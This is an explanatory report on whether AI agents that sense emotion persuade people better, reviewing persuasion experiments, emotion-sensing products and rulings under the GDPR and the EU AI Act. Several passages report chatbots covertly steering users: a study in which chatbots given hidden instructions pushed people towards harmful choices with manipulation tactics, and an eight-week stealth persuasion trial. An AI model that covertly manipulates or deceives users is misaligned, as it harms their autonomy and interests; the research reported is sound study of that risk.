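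Some evaluations test only whether a reply suits an emotion. For *Sympatheia* (2026), a voice assistant that uses both face and speech, ten people recorded neutral questions while putting on seven prompted expressions. Its replies are judged on how well they adapt to the stated emotion, and the instructions explicitly exclude whether the user sounds emotional. A high score would show that the assistant can sound sympathetic to someone pretending to be sad. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026) comes closer to testing manipulation. Its chatbot was instructed to evoke a chosen emotion in the user without naming it, and to stop once it judged it had succeeded or after five exchanges. The task covered the first of the two links in Farina's example, evoking an emotion, but not the second, from the emotion to a purchase or a belief.

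In 2015 Daniel McDuff and colleagues used facial expressions to predict the success of advertisements, analysing more than 12,000 webcam recordings of people watching 170 advertisements. Clear expressions were rare in individual recordings, but the combined responses predicted which advertisements people liked and, less accurately, which ones changed their intention to buy. A real-time agent cannot combine responses from many viewers in this way.

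### Expressing an emotion and sensing one

An agent can express emotion through its voice, face or wording without sensing the user's emotion, which requires a microphone, a camera or some other source of readings. Many products do both, so it is easy to credit the sensing with an effect that the agent's expression caused.

An agent can influence people by displaying emotion, even without detecting how they feel. In 2011 Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch found that people in a negotiation conceded more to a computer agent that displayed anger than to one that displayed happiness.

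*Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (Sumi and Osawa, 2026) tested whether a virtual dog, cat and horse could persuade people to throw away rubbish, feed the animal or put down a phone. In several of the tasks, animals with expressive behaviour made their wishes clearer than a dog that only barked, and did better on some measures of what people did. The barking dog also lacked cues that directed people's attention, which may explain part of the difference. The designers had fixed all the animals' behaviour in advance.

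Voice agents are the most likely to cause confusion, because a well-judged tone gives the impression of an attentive listener. In *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues (2024) had 212 people talk to an agent that recommended a camera. One version matched its prosody, the rhythm and stress of its speech, to what the user already knew, as speakers do when they stress a word that carries new information and say it more lightly the second time. This voice produced a better attitude to the brand than a text agent did, apparently because it seemed more human and more personal. But an agent can match its stress to the conversation by keeping track of what it has already said, without any information about how the user feels, even if the user feels understood.

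The largest body of evidence comes from *The AI Voice Assortment Problem* (Jia, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports five randomised field experiments with 123,946 automated sales calls. No voice was best for everyone. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a coquettish one. The voice's apparent age made no difference overall, and its gender mattered only in combination with its tone. The effects also varied with the customer's gender, the product's price, the city and whether the call came on a weekday.

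This is good evidence that tone affects sales, and some evidence that an agent gains from matching its manner to the customer. But before it dials, a company knows the price, the day and often the customer's gender and city, so it could choose the voice in advance without analysing the customer's speech. To show that sensing adds something, an experiment would have to compare a voice chosen from these facts alone with one that also changes in response to the customer's tone, using the same set of voices in both conditions.

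In the sales calls, Jia and colleagues found that statements worked better than questions, including rhetorical ones. This makes it more plausible that the chatbot that received heart rate and pupil size was rated higher partly because it asked fewer questions.

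## How far AI persuades without sensing emotion

A chatbot that receives only typed words can already change people's opinions. Emotion sensing helps a persuader only if it improves on that, so its value depends on how well chatbots persuade without it, and why. The largest study of both questions is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues published in *Science* in 2025.

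### What makes a text chatbot persuasive

In three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that nobody had tried to persuade.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect without it (percentage points) | Gain from it |
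|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | +1.59 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open models | 7.3 | +2.32 |
| The same, commercial models | 9.8 | +0.63 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | +2.29 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | +0.43 |

A model's size mattered less than the training developers add after its initial training. In a direct comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart, which is more than the study's trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

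The team trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move it most. This resembles the loop that Rosenberg fears, except that it uses only the text the person types to sense how they are responding.

The team compared eight strategies, and telling the model to use facts persuaded people most. With that instruction, a newer version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with other instructions, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The errors probably didn't help persuade people, because telling another model to make things up produced more false claims without making it more persuasive.

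Simply telling the model to be persuasive worked better than two strategies that depend on attention to the listener: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judging and draws out the person's own experience. The models of early 2025 may just have been bad at these techniques, but the result still gives little support to the idea that sensitivity to the person is the main thing persuasive chatbots lack.

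### Why two studies disagree about personal data

The researchers gave the models personal information in several ways. The simplest was to add the participant's starting opinion, and a written explanation of it, to the prompt. Other versions also used nine facts such as age, gender and party to train the chatbot or choose its replies. No method increased persuasion by more than one point. The average gain was 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the persuasive effect of conversations without the information.

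*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. Participants debated either GPT-4 or another person, and some opponents received the participant's demographic details. When GPT-4 had these details and the human and AI opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time.

Participants in this study argued an assigned side in a structured debate, whereas those in the levers study discussed an opinion they had given as their own. The more important difference is what each study compared. The 64.4% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to human opponents, so it combines any advantage GPT-4 has over people with any gain from the data. GPT-4 without the data also did somewhat better than people, but the difference was not statistically clear. The levers study isolated the effect of personal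 information by comparing chatbots with and without it.

Salvi and colleagues also report their result as odds. Participants who debated GPT-4 with the personal data had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards. This is the same finding as the 64.4%, since

1.812 / (1 + 1.812) = 0.644.

Both figures measure how often one persuader beats another, not how far opinions move, so they cannot be compared with a gain of 0.43 points. The estimate is also rough, with an interval from 26% to 161%, because the study divided 900 participants among 12 conditions. The two studies are compatible if personal data helps a little and GPT-4 was a good debater even without it.

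Argyle and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, agree with the levers study on this point. They found no evidence that tailoring a message to its reader worked much better than using one generic message. They also found no great benefit from a live exchange, whereas in the levers study a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further than a written message from the same model. The levers study's result is more convincing because its sample was much larger, so a chatbot could still gain something from a person's reactions.

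Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had chatbots argue for election candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland, and also concluded that the models relied on relevant facts and evidence rather than sophisticated psychological techniques. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Replies that seemed more personal were also correlated with larger shifts, but they may not have caused them. A chatbot can give more personal replies to people who write more, and those people may be more open to discussion.

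### Against debate champions and paid canvassers

If persuasion depends on information, an AI should be more persuasive than even expert humans, because it can produce so much information so quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. It also beat 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, by 5.9 points.

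The canvassers are probably used to watching people's faces, which they couldn't do in a typed chat, so the gap might have been smaller if they had met people in person. But the AI was more persuasive even though it couldn't see faces either.

Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI's lead over the debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

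Reading people skilfully did not clearly make persuaders more effective. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or reflective listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Persuaders chose their own approach, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison. But Hackenburg and colleagues also cite an experiment with video conversations in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not increase persuasion.

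Most of the effect had faded by September 2026, when the team contacted participants again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to signatures and money

An operator who wants sales or signatures cares about what people do. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for a conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

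*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also covers petitions. Participants who wanted to sign had to visit a separate website and enter their name and email address. Talking to a persuasive chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The second experiment compared eight strategies, including stirring the person's emotions. All eight worked, and their effects ranged only from 16.2 to 23.7 points. The best strategy let the model combine the other seven and choose among them as the conversation went on. It beat the best single strategy, which was to help people plan when and how to act, by 2.5 points.

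That figure is a rough estimate of the benefit of adapting to a person based on text, because the combined strategy also had more techniques to draw on. But if every approach works about equally well, an agent has little to gain from reading emotions to choose between them.

The petition experiments also suggest a different use for sensing. The chatbots changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, and behaviour mostly among people who already did. An agent could use a sensor to detect unstated sympathy and decide when to stop arguing and ask for the signature, though it could often learn the same thing by asking a single question.

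### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

All these participants had agreed to take part in a study and gave the chatbot their attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to the hidden influence that Rosenberg describes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

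Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The hidden effect was probably smaller because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot that is helping them with something else. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments overstate the danger to democracy because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

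In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside studies. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks real-world influence is harder to achieve than laboratory results suggest.

This matters for sensing because a camera cannot make anyone bring up economic policy, though it might help an agent keep someone's attention or notice a good moment to raise a subject. The hidden chatbot had no emotion readings. The result also transfers poorly to shopping, because someone who asks a sales assistant about a car has already raised the subject the assistant wants to persuade them about.

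### Persuasion by voice

Spoken conversations would give an agent more to sense, and two studies show that AI can persuade people in them. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far. Most then talked with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. A version that maintained that feminism had not gone far enough moved opinions 0.96 points in that direction, compared with people who only recorded their own views. A version with the opposite stance moved them 0.38 points the other way. Neither version had instructions to persuade.

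Frantzi and colleagues also checked whether flattering and accommodating behaviour made the chatbot more persuasive. This behaviour was associated with higher ratings of persuasiveness (by 1.70 points) but not with opinion change, another sign that a pleasant agent can seem more convincing than it is. However, the chatbot behaved this way in about nine conversations out of ten, which left few others for comparison. The data are therefore consistent with an effect on opinion change of half a point in either direction.

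*The Sound of Persuasion* reports a larger experiment in which 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their political views. All the agents had the same instructions, but some had a male voice and others a female one. The voice's gender made no overall difference to persuasion, although agents with female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clashed with gender stereotypes.

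Neither experiment varied whether the agent could use the caller's tone. In the feminism study, separate software turned GPT-4o's written replies into speech, and the model apparently received only a transcript of what people said. The study therefore shows that a chatbot can persuade people in a spoken conversation without detecting emotion in their voices.

### Exploiting emotion through text

An agent can also play on people's feelings without a sensor. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about money or relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. In the relationship dilemmas, the harmful options included blaming oneself and withdrawing from the problem. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a chatbot and rated them again.

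One chatbot tried to help, a second had a hidden instruction to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of established manipulation tactics. In the emotional dilemmas, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the second chatbot and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the helpful one. In the financial dilemmas, the rates were about 60% for both manipulative chatbots and 28.3% for the helpful one (35.8% in the paper's abstract).

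The chatbot with the list adapted its tactics to the subject. It tried to make people feel good in 45.8% of its replies about emotional dilemmas and 29.8% of those about money, where it used diversion and urgency more often. It could adapt this way because the dilemma and the person's messages revealed the person's weak point. Most people still called the manipulative chatbots helpful.

The choices were hypothetical, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often people would harm themselves or lose real money. Comparing the two manipulative chatbots is more informative. Giving one a list of psychological tactics barely changed how often people switched, so the model may already have been able to influence people well enough without it. To manipulate people through their emotions, an operator needs a harmful aim and a capable model more than special equipment.

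### Would mood add more than demographics?

The levers study gives sceptics a good argument. As with the invented shopping assistant, tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. The models knew each participant's starting opinion and stated reasons, and some also knew the person's age, gender and politics, yet they gained less than half a point from tailoring. The researchers take this as support for theories in which people respond to messages in broadly similar ways. A person's own explanation of a view seems more useful for changing it than a guess about their mood, so reading mood from a pulse or a frown may add even less.

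Errors in the readings make this worse. Suppose that half of an agent's listeners are tense and half are relaxed, and that the right appeal for each moves opinions *d* points further than the wrong one. If the two appeals work equally well on average, a sensor with accuracy *a* adds

gain = (2*a* − 1) × *d*/2.

An observer who judges the strength of an emotion from a face alone is right about 60% of the time, according to the earlier calculation. At that accuracy, the gain is one tenth of *d*. To add one point, the right appeal would have to beat the wrong one by 10 points, which is more than the average effect of a whole conversation in the levers study. With a perfect sensor, the difference would still have to be 2 points.

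However, demographic data cannot show whether the previous argument worked, because details such as age stay the same throughout a conversation. The levers study collected all its personal data before the chat began. A live reading could show that a listener lost interest halfway through a reply or grew tense when the price came up, and the agent could then change its approach. The gain might also build up over several turns, whereas the calculation covers one choice. None of these studies tested either possibility, so the 0.43 points cannot serve as an upper limit on what sensing could add.

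A weakness of the reply is that text also changes during a conversation. The system that picked among 12 drafts already accounted for everything the person had typed. In a political debate, a sensor may rarely add to that, since people who disagree usually say why. It could add more when people say little, like a customer who answers "fine" on a sales call, or when they say nothing, as in Rosenberg's coffeehouse.

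An experiment to settle the matter may have to be very large. Suppose that individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of half a point, researchers would need about 14,000 people with sensing and 14,000 without:

2 × 7.84 / (0.5/15)² ≈ 14,100.

About 140 people in each group would be enough to detect a gain of 5 points. The experiment with heart rate and pupil size found an effect on attitudes of 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, or 9.5 points out of 100. That is about the effect of a whole conversation in the levers study, and roughly 20 times the gain from personal data. Such a large effect from two noisy bodily signals is hard to believe, especially in such a small study.

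## Commercial emotion sensing and two rulings against it

Companies already sell emotion sensing for sales calls, customer service and advertising, although no experiment has yet been large enough to show whether it persuades anyone. Their documentation is fairly clear about what the software measures, but much vaguer about whether people know they are being measured and whether the readings change what those people do.

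### A voice agent that chose its own tone

Until 13 November 2026, Hume AI sold the Empathic Voice Interface, a voice agent that handled every step from measuring a user's voice to replying. Hume AI's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)* describes how the agent measured the "tune, rhythm, and timbre" of speech and used the results to choose its words and tone. It was apologetic when users sounded frustrated and sympathetic when they sounded sad. It also used the voice to judge when the user had finished speaking, which is useful in any fast conversation. Developers could add a language model from another company, such as Google or OpenAI. They also received a transcript with expression scores for each sentence, and decided whether to tell users about the scores.

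Alan Cowen, the psychologist behind semantic space theory, founded Hume AI in 2021 after leading an affective computing team at Google, according to Contrary Research's *Hume AI*, an investor's profile of the company. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* reports that in January 2026 Google DeepMind licensed Hume's technology and agreed to hire Cowen and several of Hume's top engineers. Hume is still a separate company, and its *About* page now describes it as a supplier of datasets and evaluations to companies that build voice AI.

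Hume AI still sells the sensing part as its *Expression Measurement API*, which lets a developer stream microphone audio or camera images and get scores back during the conversation. The software has 415 labels for vocal expressions and 190 for voice qualities, such as "monotone". For faces, it has 48 expressions and 27 visible features, such as a smile. By default it scores the two largest faces in the picture, so it may also score someone sitting next to the customer.

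Hume AI's *Turn human expression into measurements your AI can use* suggests using the scores to guide a voice agent's next response, tone or pace. Any developer can therefore use them to rebuild this feedback loop with another company's voice.

The same sales material offers two main pieces of evidence. The audio model had the highest AUC of 11 systems across 32 public datasets. (AUC is the chance that a recording with a given label scores higher than one without it.) On a set of synthetic faces, the face model agreed with experts' ratings better than its rivals. Synthetic faces have no feelings, so that test can only measure how an expression looks. *The Science of What a Voice Reveals*, an article by Hume AI, defines emotional meaning as what human listeners perceive. By that standard, a model that agrees with listeners is right even when the speaker reports a different emotion, as speakers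 often did in the tests that compared voice models with self-reports.

Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for an earlier version that closed in June 2026, warns developers that the scores are "not a direct readout" of what someone is experiencing. It also suggests turning them into a sentence such as "The user sounds calm but a little frustrated" and adding that to a language model's prompt. This sentence describes how the user sounds, but a language model may treat it as a fact about how the user feels.

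### Agents that use the camera

At a public event in May 2024, an OpenAI researcher showed ChatGPT his face and asked what he was feeling. Prégent recounts that it said he looked happy and cheerful, then asked him why. A general-purpose model can therefore sense emotion and follow up on it without specialised software. In 2025 the American company Tavus released Raven-0, a model that analyses the user's camera feed so that a video agent can take the user's expressions and surroundings into account.

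Newer companies want to make the exchange continuous. Schlosser (2026), in *Seattle's Nuance Labs raises $50M to give AI models human expression*, describes a "full-duplex" model, which processes a person's conversational cues while producing its own. An agent built on it could change its expression while the customer is still talking. Tech.eu's *Interhuman AI wants to teach AI what humans say without words* (2026) covers a Copenhagen company whose models interpret tone of voice and body language. Prégent also mentions Kopernica, a platform Neurologyca launched in 2025. It is supposed to build a picture of each user's current state, typical patterns and "likely reactions".

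The last of these comes closest to Rosenberg's worry about a system that remembers what works on each person. These are product and funding announcements, though. They show that investors and developers expect demand, but not that the agents change anyone's mind.

Someone who turns on a camera so that a video agent can see them may not know that software is also scoring their expression. MorphCast, which sells facial emotion software, proposes using it in video calls to analyse participants' faces and give prompts in real time. Its guidelines tell customers to get explicit and informed consent first. Consent matters most when only one side gets the prompts, as a seller might in a call with a buyer.

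### Sales calls and advertisements

Other tools leave the persuading to a human. Vonage's *Sentiment analysis* describes a bot that joins a phone call, analyses the caller's sentiment live and alerts a supervisor when the caller seems dissatisfied. The supervisor then coaches the employee by text or by "whisper", which the caller cannot hear. Hume AI suggests that sales teams find the moment when a recorded call changed tone and review their approach. In 2022 the software company Uniphore launched a product that analysed customers' faces, voices and words during video sales calls and gave the seller live scores. A caller may have heard that the company records calls for quality, but would learn little from that about emotion analysis.

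Facial testing of advertisements is the oldest of these businesses. A camera films people as they watch a commercial, and the advertiser uses the results to edit the commercial or choose between versions. Other people see the chosen version later, so the commercial does not respond to the test viewer in real time. People in such tests normally join a panel and agree to the filming. Contrary Research reports that Affectiva, which developed AFFDEX, had analysed more than 10 million face videos from 90 countries by February 2025, and that its rival Entropik served more than 150 brands.

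This business also has the best evidence behind it. The study of 170 advertisements described earlier supports using viewers' combined expressions to compare commercials, but it does not show that editing a commercial in response to those expressions increases sales.

### The experiment that vendors could run

Claims about results for customers are much weaker. According to Contrary Research, Vonova cut its operating costs by 40% and resolved 20% more queries with agents built on Hume's voice interface, and hpy, which makes software for therapists, increased follow-through on therapeutic tasks by 70%. None of these figures comes with a control group. A business that replaces a phone menu with a talking agent may save money and solve more problems even if the agent ignores emotion. A fair comparison would keep the agent and switch off only the emotion readings.

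In its FAQ, Hume advises developers to ask whether expression and language together predict outcomes such as customer satisfaction better than language alone. It also suggests including expression in A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a product.

Such a test would be cheap for a large business. Suppose that 20% of sales calls succeed and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 21%. It would need about

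2 × 7.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.01² ≈ 25,000

calls with the readings and 25,000 without. A call centre that handles 10,000 calls a day could finish in five days. Some companies may well have done this and kept the answer to themselves, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence that sensing fails. It does mean that a buyer has little reason to believe the sales claims.

### What the companies prohibit

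Microsoft launched emotion recognition in its Face service in 2016 and announced in June 2022 that it would retire the feature, along with software that guessed a person's gender and age. New customers lost access immediately, and existing ones had a year to stop using it. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, cited the lack of scientific consensus on what emotions are, doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy. Microsoft made an exception for accessibility tools, such as an app that describes surroundings to blind people.

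Amazon launched a rival service in the same year as Microsoft but kept its emotion labels. It warned developers that the labels describe how a face looks and should not be used to determine what the person feels. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition closely follows the EU AI Act's ban and does not cover a person shopping at home.

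Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* set a broader condition, requiring all commercial customers to follow the rules of The Hume Initiative, an ethics body connected to the company. The Initiative's *Guiding Principles* call for the "ongoing informed consent" of the people the technology affects. A company that followed this rule would avoid most of the legal trouble described below. However, Hume supplies the software while its customers deal with the people affected, so the rule protects those people only if Hume finds out about violations and acts on them.

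### Budapest Bank

A Hungarian bank analysed its callers' emotions without telling them. The national data protection authority noticed this during another procedure, according to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from the EDPB, the board that brings together the EU's data protection authorities. SCL's *Hungarian data protection authority issues EUR 650,000 fine over data processing* (2022) adds that the authority opened an investigation on its own initiative in 2021. The authority reached its decision on 8 February 2022. Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), identifies the bank as Budapest Bank.

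The bank recorded all its customer service calls, and software analysed the new recordings each night. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* explains that the software looked for listed keywords, assessed the speaker's emotional state and stored the results with the call. The bank used the results to check the quality of calls, prevent complaints and rate its staff. According to Enforcement Tracker, it also used a caller's apparent mood to decide whether to phone back, partly to avoid losing the customer. This was a slow version of Rosenberg's loop, since the software assessed emotions overnight and an employee then acted on the results.

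Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), a law firm's commentary, reports that the bank said it did not tell callers about the software because doing so would have made the introduction to each call too long.

The authority found that the bank had infringed a long list of GDPR provisions:

| Provision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Articles 5(1)(a), 12(1) and 13 | Handling data lawfully and fairly, and telling people clearly what happens to it |
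| Articles 5(1)(b) and 6(4) | Using data only for the stated purposes or compatible ones |
| Article 6(1) | Having a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest |
| Article 21(1) and (2) | Respecting people's right to object, including to direct marketing |
| Articles 24(1) and 25(1) and (2) | Building data protection into the system, with protective default settings |

Several of these failures follow from the first, since callers cannot object to an analysis they do not know about. A better announcement would not have been enough, however, because the bank also lacked a valid legal basis. It had relied on its legitimate interests in keeping customers and working efficiently. The GDPR allows this only if the other person's interests and rights do not outweigh the company's, and the authority found that the bank had not properly weighed them. In the authority's view,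 only freely given, informed consent could justify analysing the emotions in these calls.

That standard is demanding, because consent is hardly free if a customer has to accept emotion analysis to report a stolen card. A bank would have to offer the same service without the analysis, much as Wei and colleagues proposed for their chatbot.

The authority ordered the bank to comply and fined it 250 million forints, about €650,000. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* calls this the highest data protection fine in Hungary at the time.

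The authority treated the analysis as profiling because the software used personal data to analyse or predict customers' satisfaction. The law firm Lewis Silkin finds this "slightly concerning", since an employee still made the decision and Article 22 restricts only decisions based solely on automated processing. But the GDPR treats profiling and automated decisions separately. Profiling means using automated processing to evaluate something about a person, whoever acts on the result, and the EDPB's list of infringements does not include Article 22. The authority's reading therefore seems sound, and a company cannot avoid a finding of profiling just by having an employee make the decision.

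### When the GDPR treats an emotion as sensitive

Article 9 of the GDPR gives stricter protection to "special categories" of personal data. These include data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation, but not emotions. Biometric data qualify only when someone uses them to uniquely identify a person. A voice recording is therefore not automatically special category data, even if software measures its pitch and rhythm.

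Whether a recording counts as sensitive data depends on what the company does with it and what the result reveals. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers data that indirectly reveals a protected fact. An emotion score can therefore become sensitive if someone can infer such a fact from it.

| Use of a recording | Special category? |
|---|---|
| Scoring how frustrated a caller sounds | Usually not |
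| Matching the voice to a stored voiceprint to verify the caller | Yes, biometric identification |
| Inferring that the caller may be depressed | Yes, health |
| Inferring political views from reactions to a campaign video | Yes, political opinions |

The first and third rows can be hard to tell apart. A low, flat voice on one call may be tiredness, but a record of such calls over six months may start to look like information about mental health. Once data fall under Article 9, a legitimate interest is no longer enough, and a company selling something would usually need explicit consent. The infringements in the Hungarian case did not include Article 9, so treating callers' moods as ordinary personal data was enough for the fine.

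### Screens in the São Paulo metro

The Brazilian case concerned people who had not started a conversation. In 2018 ViaQuatro, which runs Line 4 of the São Paulo metro, installed "interactive digital doors" in seven stations, with cameras next to advertising panels. Biometric Update's *Metro facial biometrics, emotion, gender detection system legitimacy disputed in Brazil court* names the American company AdMobilize as the supplier and reports that the system allegedly detected passengers' emotion, age and gender without using personal information. The digital rights group Access Now disputed that defence.

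The consumer group Idec sued ViaQuatro on 30 August 2018. *Amicus Curiae* (2019), a brief filed in the case by the children's organisation Alana, quotes Idec's complaint that the screens amounted to automated market research without the participants' permission. Idec argued that ViaQuatro could sell the data to other companies, which could then use the reactions to target their advertising. It asked the court to stop the sensors and to fine ViaQuatro R$50,000 for each day it disobeyed. The system sorted faces into children, young people and adults, which would explain Alana's interest in the case.

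These passengers had to use the platform to catch their train, whereas a person who dislikes a camera in a shop can go to another shop. In September 2018 a judge provisionally ordered ViaQuatro to stop collecting the data.

Judge Patrícia Martins Conceição issued the final judgment at first instance on 7 May 2021. TJSP's *Judgment* describes the case as a public class action over the collection and processing of images and biometric data. According to Global Freedom of Expression's *IDEC vs. Via Quatro* (2022), the court granted Idec's claims in part and found that ViaQuatro had violated passengers' rights to image privacy and freedom of information. These grounds did not depend on Brazil's general data protection law, which had passed two weeks before the lawsuit and took effect only in 2020.

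Idec, the public defender and the public prosecutor's office appealed for a larger sum, and ViaQuatro appealed against its conviction. Idec (2023) reports that on 10 May 2023 the São Paulo Court of Justice ruled against the company again and raised the sum from R$100,000 to R$500,000. The new sum was about US$100,000 at the time, or ten days of the daily penalty that Idec had requested. This is a small sum for a company that runs a metro line, although ViaQuatro also lost the use of the system.

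### Accuracy and influence

Neither case depended on whether the readings were correct, since none of the listed infringements requires a finding of inaccuracy. However accurate the software was, Budapest Bank still lacked a legal basis and failed to inform callers, and ViaQuatro still used passengers' images without permission. DLA Piper says the Hungarian authority did highlight how poorly the bank's software predicted customers' emotions. That may have made the bank's interests look weaker, since a company gains little from readings that don't work.

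The cases also did not require proof of an effect on behaviour. Budapest Bank wanted to keep unhappy customers, but the authority did not need to know whether any stayed because of a call. The Brazilian courts did not need to know whether any passenger bought something. The cases therefore do not prove that emotion sensing manipulates customers, or that it doesn't work.

Idec won without the large experiment needed to show persuasion, which is an advantage for anyone who wants to stop an unwanted system. But an operator who informs people properly and obtains real consent would face neither of the main objections, even if the system proved very good at manipulating them. Other rules have to deal with that operator, mainly laws against unfair commercial practices and the EU AI Act, which treats customers in a call centre differently from employees.

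### What the British public worries about

Many people would probably refuse if a company asked them clearly. *On manipulation by emotional AI*, by researchers at four British universities, examined how adults in the UK see emotional AI. The researchers began with 10 focus groups, totalling 46 people, that included older and younger people, disabled people and members of ethnic minorities. Because emotion profiling is abstract, they used design fiction, in which participants discuss imagined but realistic products in everyday settings such as homes, cars and workplaces.

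Participants raised manipulation mainly in connection with social media and "emotoys", toys that respond to a child's face and voice. They connected emotion profiling on social media with deepfakes, false information and conspiracy theories. In both settings, they feared that a company could secretly exploit people's weaknesses. With social media, they also feared damage to people's ability to think rationally. These two harms are distinct, since a toy could exploit a lonely child's attachment without spreading falsehoods, and the study recommends that regulators treat them separately.

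The researchers then surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,068 people about 10 uses of emotional AI. They offered both positive and negative statements to avoid steering the answers. Large majorities were concerned about manipulation through social media and emotoys.

The survey is good evidence of what people fear, but it cannot show that the fears are justified. The researchers say that the manipulative effects of emotion profiling are unknown or unclear, and that studies of sensing through faces, voices and bodies rarely examine manipulation. In the social media example, platforms infer emotions mostly from what people write, share and click, rather than through cameras or microphones. The toy is closer to the agents in this section because it listens to a child and changes its reply.

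## What the EU AI Act bans, permits and requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Unlike the rules behind the Hungarian and Brazilian cases, it mentions emotion recognition by name. It bans the practice in workplaces and education, treats it as "high-risk" elsewhere and requires companies to tell people about it. It also bans manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people by any AI system, with or without sensors.

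Most duties fall on providers, who develop an AI system and market it or put it to use under their own name, and on deployers, who use one professionally. A company that sells emotion-sensing software is a provider, and a call centre that runs it on its calls is a deployer. The Act does not cover private use. It also exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text. A university's persuasion experiment would normally be exempt, but a shop that tests a sensor on paying customers probably would not.

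The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets the bans in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). In 2026 it added guidelines on the duty to inform, along with draft guidelines on high-risk systems. None of these is binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What counts as emotion recognition

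The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. It defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike the GDPR, the Act does not require that such data identify the person uniquely, so a shop cannot avoid the rules by showing that it never identified the people it filmed.

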